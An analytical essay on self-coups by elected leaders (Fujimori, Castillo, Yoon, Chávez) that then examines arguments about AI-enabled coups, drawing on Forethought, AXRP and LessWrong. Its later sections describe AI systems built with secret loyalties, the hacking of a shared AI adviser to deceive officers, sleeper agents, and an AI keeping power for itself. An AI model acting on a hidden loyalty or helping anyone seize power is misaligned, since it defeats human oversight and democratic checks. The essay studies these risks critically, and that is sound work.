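A leader's ability to seize more power depends on his control of several institutions. His party can supply votes and restrain rivals. The legislature can change the law for him if it is friendly, but may be able to remove him if it is hostile. Courts can strike down his actions, and the security forces decide whether anyone enforces the ruling. Control of one institution can partly make up for a lack of control over another. A president may never need soldiers if the legislature and constitutional court are loyal to him. If he controls neither, he will need soldiers who are willing to act against both.

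Coup-proofing can add to a leader's ability to seize more power. A presidential guard makes it harder for officers to remove the president, and it can protect him from judges and police. A measure that reduces ordinary coups may therefore help a leader carry out a self-coup.

### Why models of military coups do not transfer

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) estimated the risk of military coups separately from the risk of takeovers by elected leaders. His "change-point" model tests whether a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply at a certain age and stays low. In a summary of the results, *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), he counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups ended 55 of these democracies and leaders' takeovers ended 27. Six others collapsed during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

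| | Military coups | Takeovers by elected leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or stagnating economy | Higher risk | Higher risk |
| Other conditions with higher risk | The Cold War, a past military dictatorship | Natural resources, a presidential constitution |
| After about twenty years of democracy | Risk falls sharply | No lasting fall |

Svolik estimates that the fall in coup risk cuts a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. At those rates, its chance of breaking down within twenty years would fall from about 46% to about 10%.

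The results for takeovers are less certain because an analysis of only 27 cases could easily miss a modest fall in risk. Svolik also studied only completed breakdowns, so his results cannot separate disposition from ability. Oil revenue, for example, makes the presidency more valuable, but it also gives the president money to buy support.

The evidence is still strong enough that applying a model of military coups to presidents is unwise. Such models usually assign a very low risk to an old democracy with no recent coup. South Korea had gone more than forty years without a military coup when its president declared martial law in 2024. A very low estimate may well have been right about South Korea's generals, but it would not have helped predict what the president did.

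Some predictors may have opposite effects on coups and on seizures of power by incumbents. Higher military spending, for example, may make officers less likely to overthrow a president but more willing to help him close parliament. If researchers model both kinds of event together, the two effects could cancel out. This is a particular risk with the Cline Center's data, which include both.

### Peru in 1992

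Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 as an outsider, and his party held a minority of seats in Congress. He was fighting the Shining Path insurgency and an economic crisis, and Congress had begun to resist his use of decrees. The constitution also barred him from running for a second consecutive term.

On 5 April 1992 Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers surrounded the Congress building and detained opposition politicians. The commanders of the armed forces publicly backed him, and opinion polls found that most Peruvians approved. Members of Congress met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and swore in his vice-president, but the army ignored them.

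Fujimori began with little control over the legislature or the courts, so he used the army to gain it. Foreign pressure led him to hold an election for a new congress in November 1992, but his supporters won a majority and wrote a constitution that allowed him to run again. He won in 1995. In Goldsmith's data, countries that received more economic aid after a self-coup were less likely to hold competitive elections, so continued aid may help such leaders avoid them.

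Another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress on 7 December 2022, hours before it was due to vote on removing him. The armed forces and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him that day. Like Fujimori, Castillo faced a hostile Congress and courts he did not control, but Fujimori had the army's support and succeeded. Castillo was also much less popular than Fujimori had been, so comparing the two cannot show how much the army's support mattered.

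### South Korea in 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Kim Tong-hyung (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand. Several later testified that he had told them of his decision without asking for their views. After the declaration, heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly.

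A court found that Yoon had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon says he wanted to warn the opposition-controlled parliament.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Lawmakers broke through the blockade, and 190 of the 300 members took part in the vote. All 190 voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. The cabinet lifted it within hours.

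| Part of ability | Fujimori, 1992 | Yoon, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Opposed him, but could not stop him | Opposed him and voted down martial law |
| Own party | Too small to matter | Split |
| Courts | He purged them | The Constitutional Court removed him |
| Senior commanders | Backed him | Loyalists held key posts |
| Soldiers on the ground | Closed Congress | Did not stop the vote |
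| Public | Mostly approved | Crowds resisted |

GIGA, a German research institute, argues that Yoon's attempt failed only because opposition parties and civil society resisted quickly and together. It notes that he had loyalists in crucial military and security posts, and suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

Resistance was essential to stopping Yoon, but it was not the only reason he failed. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it said that parliament had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon's lack of a majority does not explain the failure either, because Fujimori also lacked one and succeeded. Yoon had loyal commanders but did not reliably control the soldiers below them, so he could not stop a hostile legislature from meeting. The crowds probably made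 those soldiers harder to control, since clearing the building would have required hurting civilians and elected politicians.

Presidents also differ from officers in that, as commanders-in-chief, they can try to create a trigger for seizing power, while most plotters have to wait for one. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). He had hoped to provoke North Korea into a response that would serve as a pretext.

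Three of the criminal cases against him have reached the following stages.

| Charges | Sentence | Stage on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Under appeal |
| Sending drones into North Korea | 23 years, reduced from 30 | Appeals court ruled on 4 December |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |

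Prosecutors again requested the death penalty in the insurrection case on 29 October. Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports that South Korean law allows only death or life imprisonment for the ringleader of an insurrection. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to Yoon Min-sik's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection* (2026).

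These sentences are far harsher than the mild consequences Zhu describes. They may deter later presidents, but only those who think they could fail. Yoon also used presidential security forces to resist arrest after his impeachment, which delayed the police for weeks but did not restore him to power.

### Why gradual aggrandizement is harder to model

Researchers can date Yoon's self-coup and say whether it succeeded, but this is much harder for Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela, which Svolik classes as an executive takeover. Chávez took office in 1999 and had a new constitution by the end of that year. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32. In 2007 voters rejected his proposal to end presidential term limits, but he held another referendum in 2009 and won.

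Chávez's attempt was spread across these steps. If researchers date the takeover to 1999, they assume that he had already decided to do everything that followed. If they date it to 2009, they leave out the decade in which he gained the power to carry it out. The 2007 defeat also differs from a failed coup because Chávez stayed in office and could try again.

The success rate depends heavily on what researchers count. Suppose a leader needs to make four changes in sequence and can try once a year. The first change has a 60% chance of success, and each success raises the chance for the next change by 10 percentage points. A failed try only delays the leader by a year.

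| Change | Chance in each try | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Friendlier electoral commission | 60% | 1.7 |
| More friendly judges | 70% | 1.4 |
| Control of broadcasting | 80% | 1.3 |
| No term limit | 90% | 1.1 |

The leader gets all four changes after about five and a half years on average. A researcher who counts every try as an attempt would find a success rate of about 73%. One who counts the whole process as a single attempt would find a rate of 100%, and one who counts only sudden, illegal acts would find no attempts.

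In this example the leader's ability grows while his disposition stays the same. A selection model like those used for coups would be hard to apply here because the outcome of one step becomes a cause of the next. Researchers could include last year's control of the courts as a predictor of this year's power grab. But control of the courts is also part of their definition of aggrandizement, so they would partly be using the early stages of a takeover to predict its later ones.

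Small steps also require less disposition to seize power than a coup does. Suppose that winning a minor change raises a leader's position from 4 to 6, while losing lowers it only to 3.5. The threshold probability of success is then 0.2, so even a cautious leader would try. Each step may seem too small for opponents to justify a confrontation, and by the time the danger is obvious, they may have lost the court or the majority they needed to stop the leader.

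Coups can also prevent researchers from seeing how a takeover would have ended. Mohamed Morsi of Egypt gave himself broad powers by decree a few months after winning the 2012 election, and replaced important generals, judges and prosecutors. The army overthrew him in July 2013. As Svolik notes, nobody can know whether Morsi would have allowed another competitive election. Coup data include the army's successful coup but no outcome for the takeover it may have interrupted.

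## Whether advanced AI changes ability, disposition or both

When President Yoon tried to shut South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, soldiers and police carried out his orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers got inside to vote. Machines that obeyed him exactly might have kept them out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize power without human supporters, even in an established democracy.

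### The argument for AI-enabled coups

The argument starts from the premise that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. A plotter needs soldiers to fight or at least stand aside, and then civil servants and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. Wolfgang Kapp's defeat by civil servants and strikers in 1920 supports this premise well.

The next premise is that AI could replace these people. Forethought considers systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's or labourer's work. The systems of April 2025 fell far short of this. But Davidson and his co-authors estimated that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

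The argument also requires that these systems serve only a few people, which could happen in three ways. First, an AI system could be openly loyal to one leader and put his orders above everything else. For example, a president might insist during a war scare that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal.

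An AI system could also have a secret loyalty. Like a human spy, it would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI company are the most likely source of secret loyalties, because they control the systems that help build later systems.

A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to hack into military systems, design new weapons or plan a political campaign, while their opponents had only weaker systems.

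The last premise is that a plotter would not need to automate or control the whole army. A few battalions have been enough for some coups when other units stayed out. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers join the side they expect to win. He suggests that 10% of an automated army might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

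Singh's theory might apply less well to automated forces than this suggests. Human commanders watch one another to judge which side will win, but a machine might not need to. If it were designed to stay out of political disputes, a plotter would not have to convince it that the coup was winning. If it were designed to defend the constitution, it would resist even a coup that seemed certain to succeed. The outcome would then depend less on what soldiers believe during the coup and more on choices designers made years earlier.

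AI could also help a coup while the soldiers are still human. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the army supports the coup. This would serve the same purpose as broadcasting from a captured radio station, but officers might trust the adviser more.

Some of these scenarios are not coup attempts under Powell and Thyne's definition. It covers a general who uses robots to unseat a president, but not a president who uses them against parliament, which is a self-coup. The standard data would also leave out a company executive's seizure of power, because he is outside the state. Hadshar later described to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours a future in which elections continue but a handful of people make the important political decisions. That might happen without a coup attempt.

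### Whether this is mainly a change in ability

An obedient robot army would raise a plotter's chance of success, so its most direct effect is on ability. But a plotter's ability has always depended partly on other people's disposition. If a plotter needs the help of several commanders, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree halves with each additional commander needed.

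| Commanders needed | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the last row, only the plotter's disposition still matters. Real commanders do not decide independently, so the figures overstate how well a large group protects a government. If all five commanders expected the coup to succeed, they might all join.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument about Claude Mythos, an AI model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help and that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The post argues that such models reduce the "minimum viable coalition" needed to disrupt a government, because a small group can attack important systems faster and with less expertise. Disrupting a government falls far short of governing, but it could stop loyal forces from intervening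 at the decisive moment.

Removing people from the security forces affects rulers and plotters differently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways members of these forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it treats them or their communities badly enough, and they can refuse its orders. Automation weakens both restraints. A ruler with an automated army may therefore face fewer ordinary coups and find a self-coup easier.

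*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job was to report incoming American missiles. In 1983 he judged a warning to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. The paper raises the question of whether this kind of disobedience could still happen with AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons.

A higher chance of success would also tempt people with weaker motives. The table uses the thresholds of three leaders from the earlier discussion of self-coups to show who would act as the chance of success, p, rises.

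| Leader's situation | Threshold | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must leave and expects prosecution | 0.2 | Tries | Tries | Tries |
| Must leave, but can retire safely | 0.6 | Does not try | Tries | Tries |
| Can stay in office lawfully | 0.93 | Does not try | Does not try | Tries |

The number of attempts rises from one to three, although none of these leaders has become more ambitious.

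As the probability of success, p, approaches 1, an actor attempts a coup whenever he values winning more than the status quo. The consequences of failure stop affecting his decision, so even a guaranteed death sentence for failed plotters would not deter anyone who was sure of success. The remaining protection is that some people do not want to rule illegally. Disposition therefore matters more when ability is high, even if AI has not changed people's dispositions.

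Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that modest safeguards could prevent many coups. Some leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if an easy chance arose. Safeguards that a determined leader could remove might still deter them. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many leaders are opportunists.

### The prize, the penalty and the fear of rivals

AI might also change what actors stand to gain or lose. An ordinary coup leader has to reward his allies and worry about the next coup. Forethought argues that a leader with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies and might stay in power indefinitely. If his country led the world in AI, he might dominate other countries too.

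That would raise W, the value of winning, for anyone who wants such power. For the officer in the original example, raising W from 10 to 40 would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4.

AI could also make holding office more valuable if governments came to raise most of their money by taxing AI companies. They would then depend less on their citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do. Svolik found that elected leaders were more likely to take over democracies that were rich in natural resources.

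A person might even see a coup as a public service. In response to *AI-enabled coups*, a post presenting the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised the argument that a coup might be an improvement if rule by a small group is only a tenth as bad as AI systems seizing power for themselves, and if the coup would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. An executive who accepted this argument would have a motive to seize power without wanting it for its own sake.

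The authors replied that a coup would probably not prevent a worse disaster, such as an AI takeover. A plotter would have to trust AI with a great deal of power, and could not rely on people to supervise it because most would oppose the coup. If the AI then handed power back to the plotter, it was probably safe enough that no AI takeover would have happened without the coup either. They agreed that people trying to prevent coups should check that their measures do not make an AI takeover more likely.

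The possibility of an AI takeover could also deter plotters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that a company able to create a secretly loyal system should worry that the system is really loyal to itself. Suppose an executive values winning at 20, the status quo at 8 and ordinary failure at −20. His plan has a 90% chance of success, a 5% chance of ordinary failure and a 5% chance that the AI keeps power. He should hold back only if he considers losing power to the AI at least nine times as bad as ordinary failure, which he might well do if he expects the AI to kill everyone.

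Davidson replied that a company that had already released the system would have accepted most of the risk of losing control of it. But he conceded that a plotter would probably want to spread the system faster than usual, especially through the army, which would give anyone worried about that risk another reason not to attempt a coup.

The risk of detection differs between companies and governments. A plotter who needs fewer accomplices has fewer potential informers. But an AI system's secret loyalty can leave evidence in stored copies of the system and in training records, which investigators might examine years later with better methods. A president can demand loyal AI openly and claim a legal right to it, so he has less to hide. In the decision rule, a greater chance of detection lowers p.

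Fear of rivals lowers S, the value of the status quo. Hadshar warns in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that publicising the danger could start a scramble for power, in which people act because they think others are about to. Suppose the officer in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will seize power if he waits, and values that outcome at −10. The expected value of the status quo falls from 4 to about −0.2, which lowers his threshold from 0.8 to 0.66. If the rival reasons the same way, each has good reason to fear the other.

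Readers on LessWrong raised the same worry, with one suggesting that leaders who believed in the risk might put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Someone replied that only one small group can win such a contest and that alliances often break, so most people would do better to cooperate against all coups. This is good advice for someone with a small chance of winning, but it is less likely to persuade a head of state.

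Automation could also create more familiar grievances. Officers who expect machines to replace them would stand to lose status and income, but would still command troops for a while. Like soldiers who expect a budget cut, they would have reason to act before the change. Forethought also expects job losses and new political conflicts to cause unrest, which has often preceded ordinary coups.

| Term | Possible effect of AI | Evidence so far |
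|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | Fewer people needed | Good evidence that people's refusal can stop coups. No AI-enabled coup to study |
| W, value of winning | Longer and more complete rule | Conjecture |
| F, value of failing | Losing control to the AI | Conjecture about both the danger and how plotters would see it |
| S, value of the status quo | Fear of rivals, lost careers, unrest | Grievances and unrest have led to ordinary coups. AI's contribution is conjecture |

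Some of the technical claims also have partial support. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. It is not established that a plotter could hide such aims from a serious military inspection. The evidence on hacking is stronger. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks.

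Davidson also mentioned a University of Zurich experiment in which, as he remembered it, AI-written Reddit posts were about as persuasive as those of the top 1% of human users. Changing a stranger's mind online is much easier than persuading a general to commit treason, so this is weak evidence about coups.

### How AI could protect governments

Governments already use AI to watch their citizens. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a study that found facial recognition helps China's government repress dissent. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. A ruler could use the same tools to find out which officers are meeting in secret. That would reduce plotters' ability to stage a coup, but officers may resent being watched if they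 know about it. Rival factions could also use the tools against one another.

Automation could also provide a new kind of counterbalancing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots. De Bruin found that members of a rival force resist coups partly because they fear the plotters would disband it. A robot guard would not need that motive to resist, but building one could still anger the regular army, as creating new human forces has done.

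Even partial automation might help a ruler. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) describes hypothetical riot-control robots that still need human operators. A few armed loyalists could supervise many unarmed operators in a small number of buildings. The operators could refuse an order, but they would be easier to watch and replace than soldiers in the street.

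These advantages could reduce ordinary coups and make self-coups easier, but they would not necessarily make every autocrat safer. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that the effects depend on a country's institutions, its civil society and how it adopts the technology. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because such states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate, and because independent AI agents might break the law or work against the regime. Automation would also leave the ruler with more unemployed and discontented citizens.

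The objection that a robot's loyalty is only simulated is strongest if AI systems are hard to control. A ruler needs a robot to obey reliably, whether or not it feels loyalty. If engineers can ensure that it does, the lack of real loyalty will not help his opponents.

### Practical obstacles to an automated coup

A drone that chooses its own targets still needs people to fuel, arm, repair and launch it, and those people can refuse to take part in a coup. A plotter could threaten them with drones from another base, but then he would need the people at that base to obey. Forethought's argument therefore depends on automating the support work as well as the fighting. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that large-scale production could bring this below $1, but the low cost would help only if the robots could do the support work.

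Davidson acknowledged on AXRP that controlling a whole army is another difficulty. An army would have hundreds of different systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than identical robots all running the same AI, and contractors and military security staff would inspect many of these systems. A company whose AI helped to design the equipment might still be unable to control it all. Davidson thought this might make a coup by a company impossible.

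Rivals with comparable AI could also stop a plotter. Davidson suggests that two companies could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, or that one company's AI could operate a robot while another's could shut it down. If each system independently had a 10% chance of being loyal to a plotter, the chance that both were would be 1%. But this protection would fail against a president who could lawfully order both companies to obey him.

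Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink as costs rise and as AI speeds up its own development. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* instead predicts that competitors, and eventually freely available models, will catch up with Mythos. That would give more institutions the means to defend themselves, but also more people the means to attack.

Davidson thinks AI could eventually make democracies much safer. He describes a country whose AI systems throughout the government and army refuse to help anyone undermine democracy (*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of his interview with the Future of Life Institute). In his view, the danger is greatest during the transition to such a system.

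Filan objected that an army of law-abiding machines could make a government too stable. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and people living under a dictator may have no lawful way to remove him. Davidson agreed that this was a serious problem. A country that automates its army has to decide in advance what the machines will do in a constitutional crisis, even if the law is unclear.

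### Whether models of human armies still apply

The closest statistical evidence comes from Choulis and colleagues, who found that armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier attempt fewer coups. Those vehicles all needed crews, so extending the result to armies without soldiers would be a guess.

The result might reverse. If two units of unmanned vehicles fought each other, few soldiers might die, so commanders would have less reason to fear a split in the army. In the earlier game with two commanders, when a fight was less harmful, each commander followed his own preference across a wider range of expectations. Coups between automated units could therefore look more like battles, in which equipment and software matter more than the appearance of victory.

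Other patterns in the data are just as hard to extend to militaries that use advanced AI. Senior officers succeed at coups more often than junior ones partly because other officers believe them, but a robot might check only whether an order carries the right authorisation. Old democracies have few military coups partly because their soldiers accept civilian rule. A model fitted to these countries' records would still forecast a low risk of coups even if machines had replaced those soldiers.

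### Military AI and its legal limits in late 2026

Armed forces already use AI to plan operations and to choose and attack targets. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to speed up the use of AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", or finding and attacking targets. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes the strategy as "AI-first". In April the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*

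Russia has deployed fully autonomous combat drones, according to Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index. Some Russian munitions identify targets without a human operator. In one demonstration, a single person controlled more than 200 drones. At that ratio, ten operators could control 2,000 drones, although other people would have to maintain them.

These weapons still fall well short of the robot army in Forethought's scenarios. Drones can kill a president or frighten a crowd, but soldiers and police still do most of the work of occupying ministries, making arrests and guarding a parliament. Davidson thinks even limited systems could help with a coup if the sitting president supported it, because the president could press the rest of the army not to intervene. He also thinks AI available in 2025 was good enough for much of the surveillance and censorship a leader might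 use to weaken a democracy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges the US Congress to restrict military AI by setting a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill, and points out that the Pentagon is moving much faster than Congress. Such a law would help to prevent coups only if the people involved could refuse an order. They would be a weak check if a president could replace them all with loyalists.

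It is less clear whether existing law would stop a president from making military robots loyal to him. Davidson thinks doing so would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, which divides control over the armed forces. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he is not confident that the text forbids making them loyal to the president. Filan added that American courts often give more weight to the text than to the framers' intentions.

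Companies can try to set limits in their contracts, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how difficult this is. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)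 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Forethought's report listed terms of service among the safeguards that a government could not remove by itself. This is still technically true, since the Pentagon did not rewrite Anthropic's terms. But a government can penalise a company that insists on such terms and buy from one that does not, so contracts are a much weaker safeguard than the report implied. They would work better if every leading company demanded the same limits, or if Congress required them.

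The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the majority of the appeals court agreed. People worried about coups should take this argument seriously, because a company that can stop a president from misusing military AI might also be able to misuse it. Hadshar similarly warns in 80,000 Hours that more government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Dividing control among several companies and branches of government would reduce both dangers, but it would also slow the armed forces, which the Pentagon is trying to avoid.

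### Estimates of the risk

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that anyone would take a step as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. Giving each of these two steps a 40% chance produces 16%, which he treated as roughly consistent with his estimate.

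He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president could attempt a coup. If each route had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19%. He thought the danger was even greater in China and Russia, where leaders already face few checks, although a coup there using AI might only strengthen the existing ruler.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI could help overthrow governments*, Davidson again put the risk of a coup in the United States at about 10%, this time over 30 years. He thought the risk would be around 2% without AI. He gave no figure for the next five years but would not rule out a coup in that time, because AI that automated its own research could improve very quickly.

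Davidson's estimate without AI is low by historical standards. Svolik put the yearly risk of breakdown for established democracies at about 1 in 200, or about 14% over 30 years. A lower figure is reasonable for the United States, which is richer and has been a democracy for longer than most countries in Svolik's data. But the gap between the two estimates without AI is larger than the 8 percentage points Davidson adds for AI.

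Researchers can test forecasts of ordinary coups against hundreds of past attempts, but there have been no AI-enabled coups to test Davidson's forecasts against. They can still track the warning signs he proposes, which include the capability gap between the leading AI company and its rivals, the share of military and government work that AI does, and how much Congress and the courts know about its use. Most of these signs concern ability. The disposition of a president or a company's chief executive is much harder to measure, and it would matter most if AI made success nearly certain.
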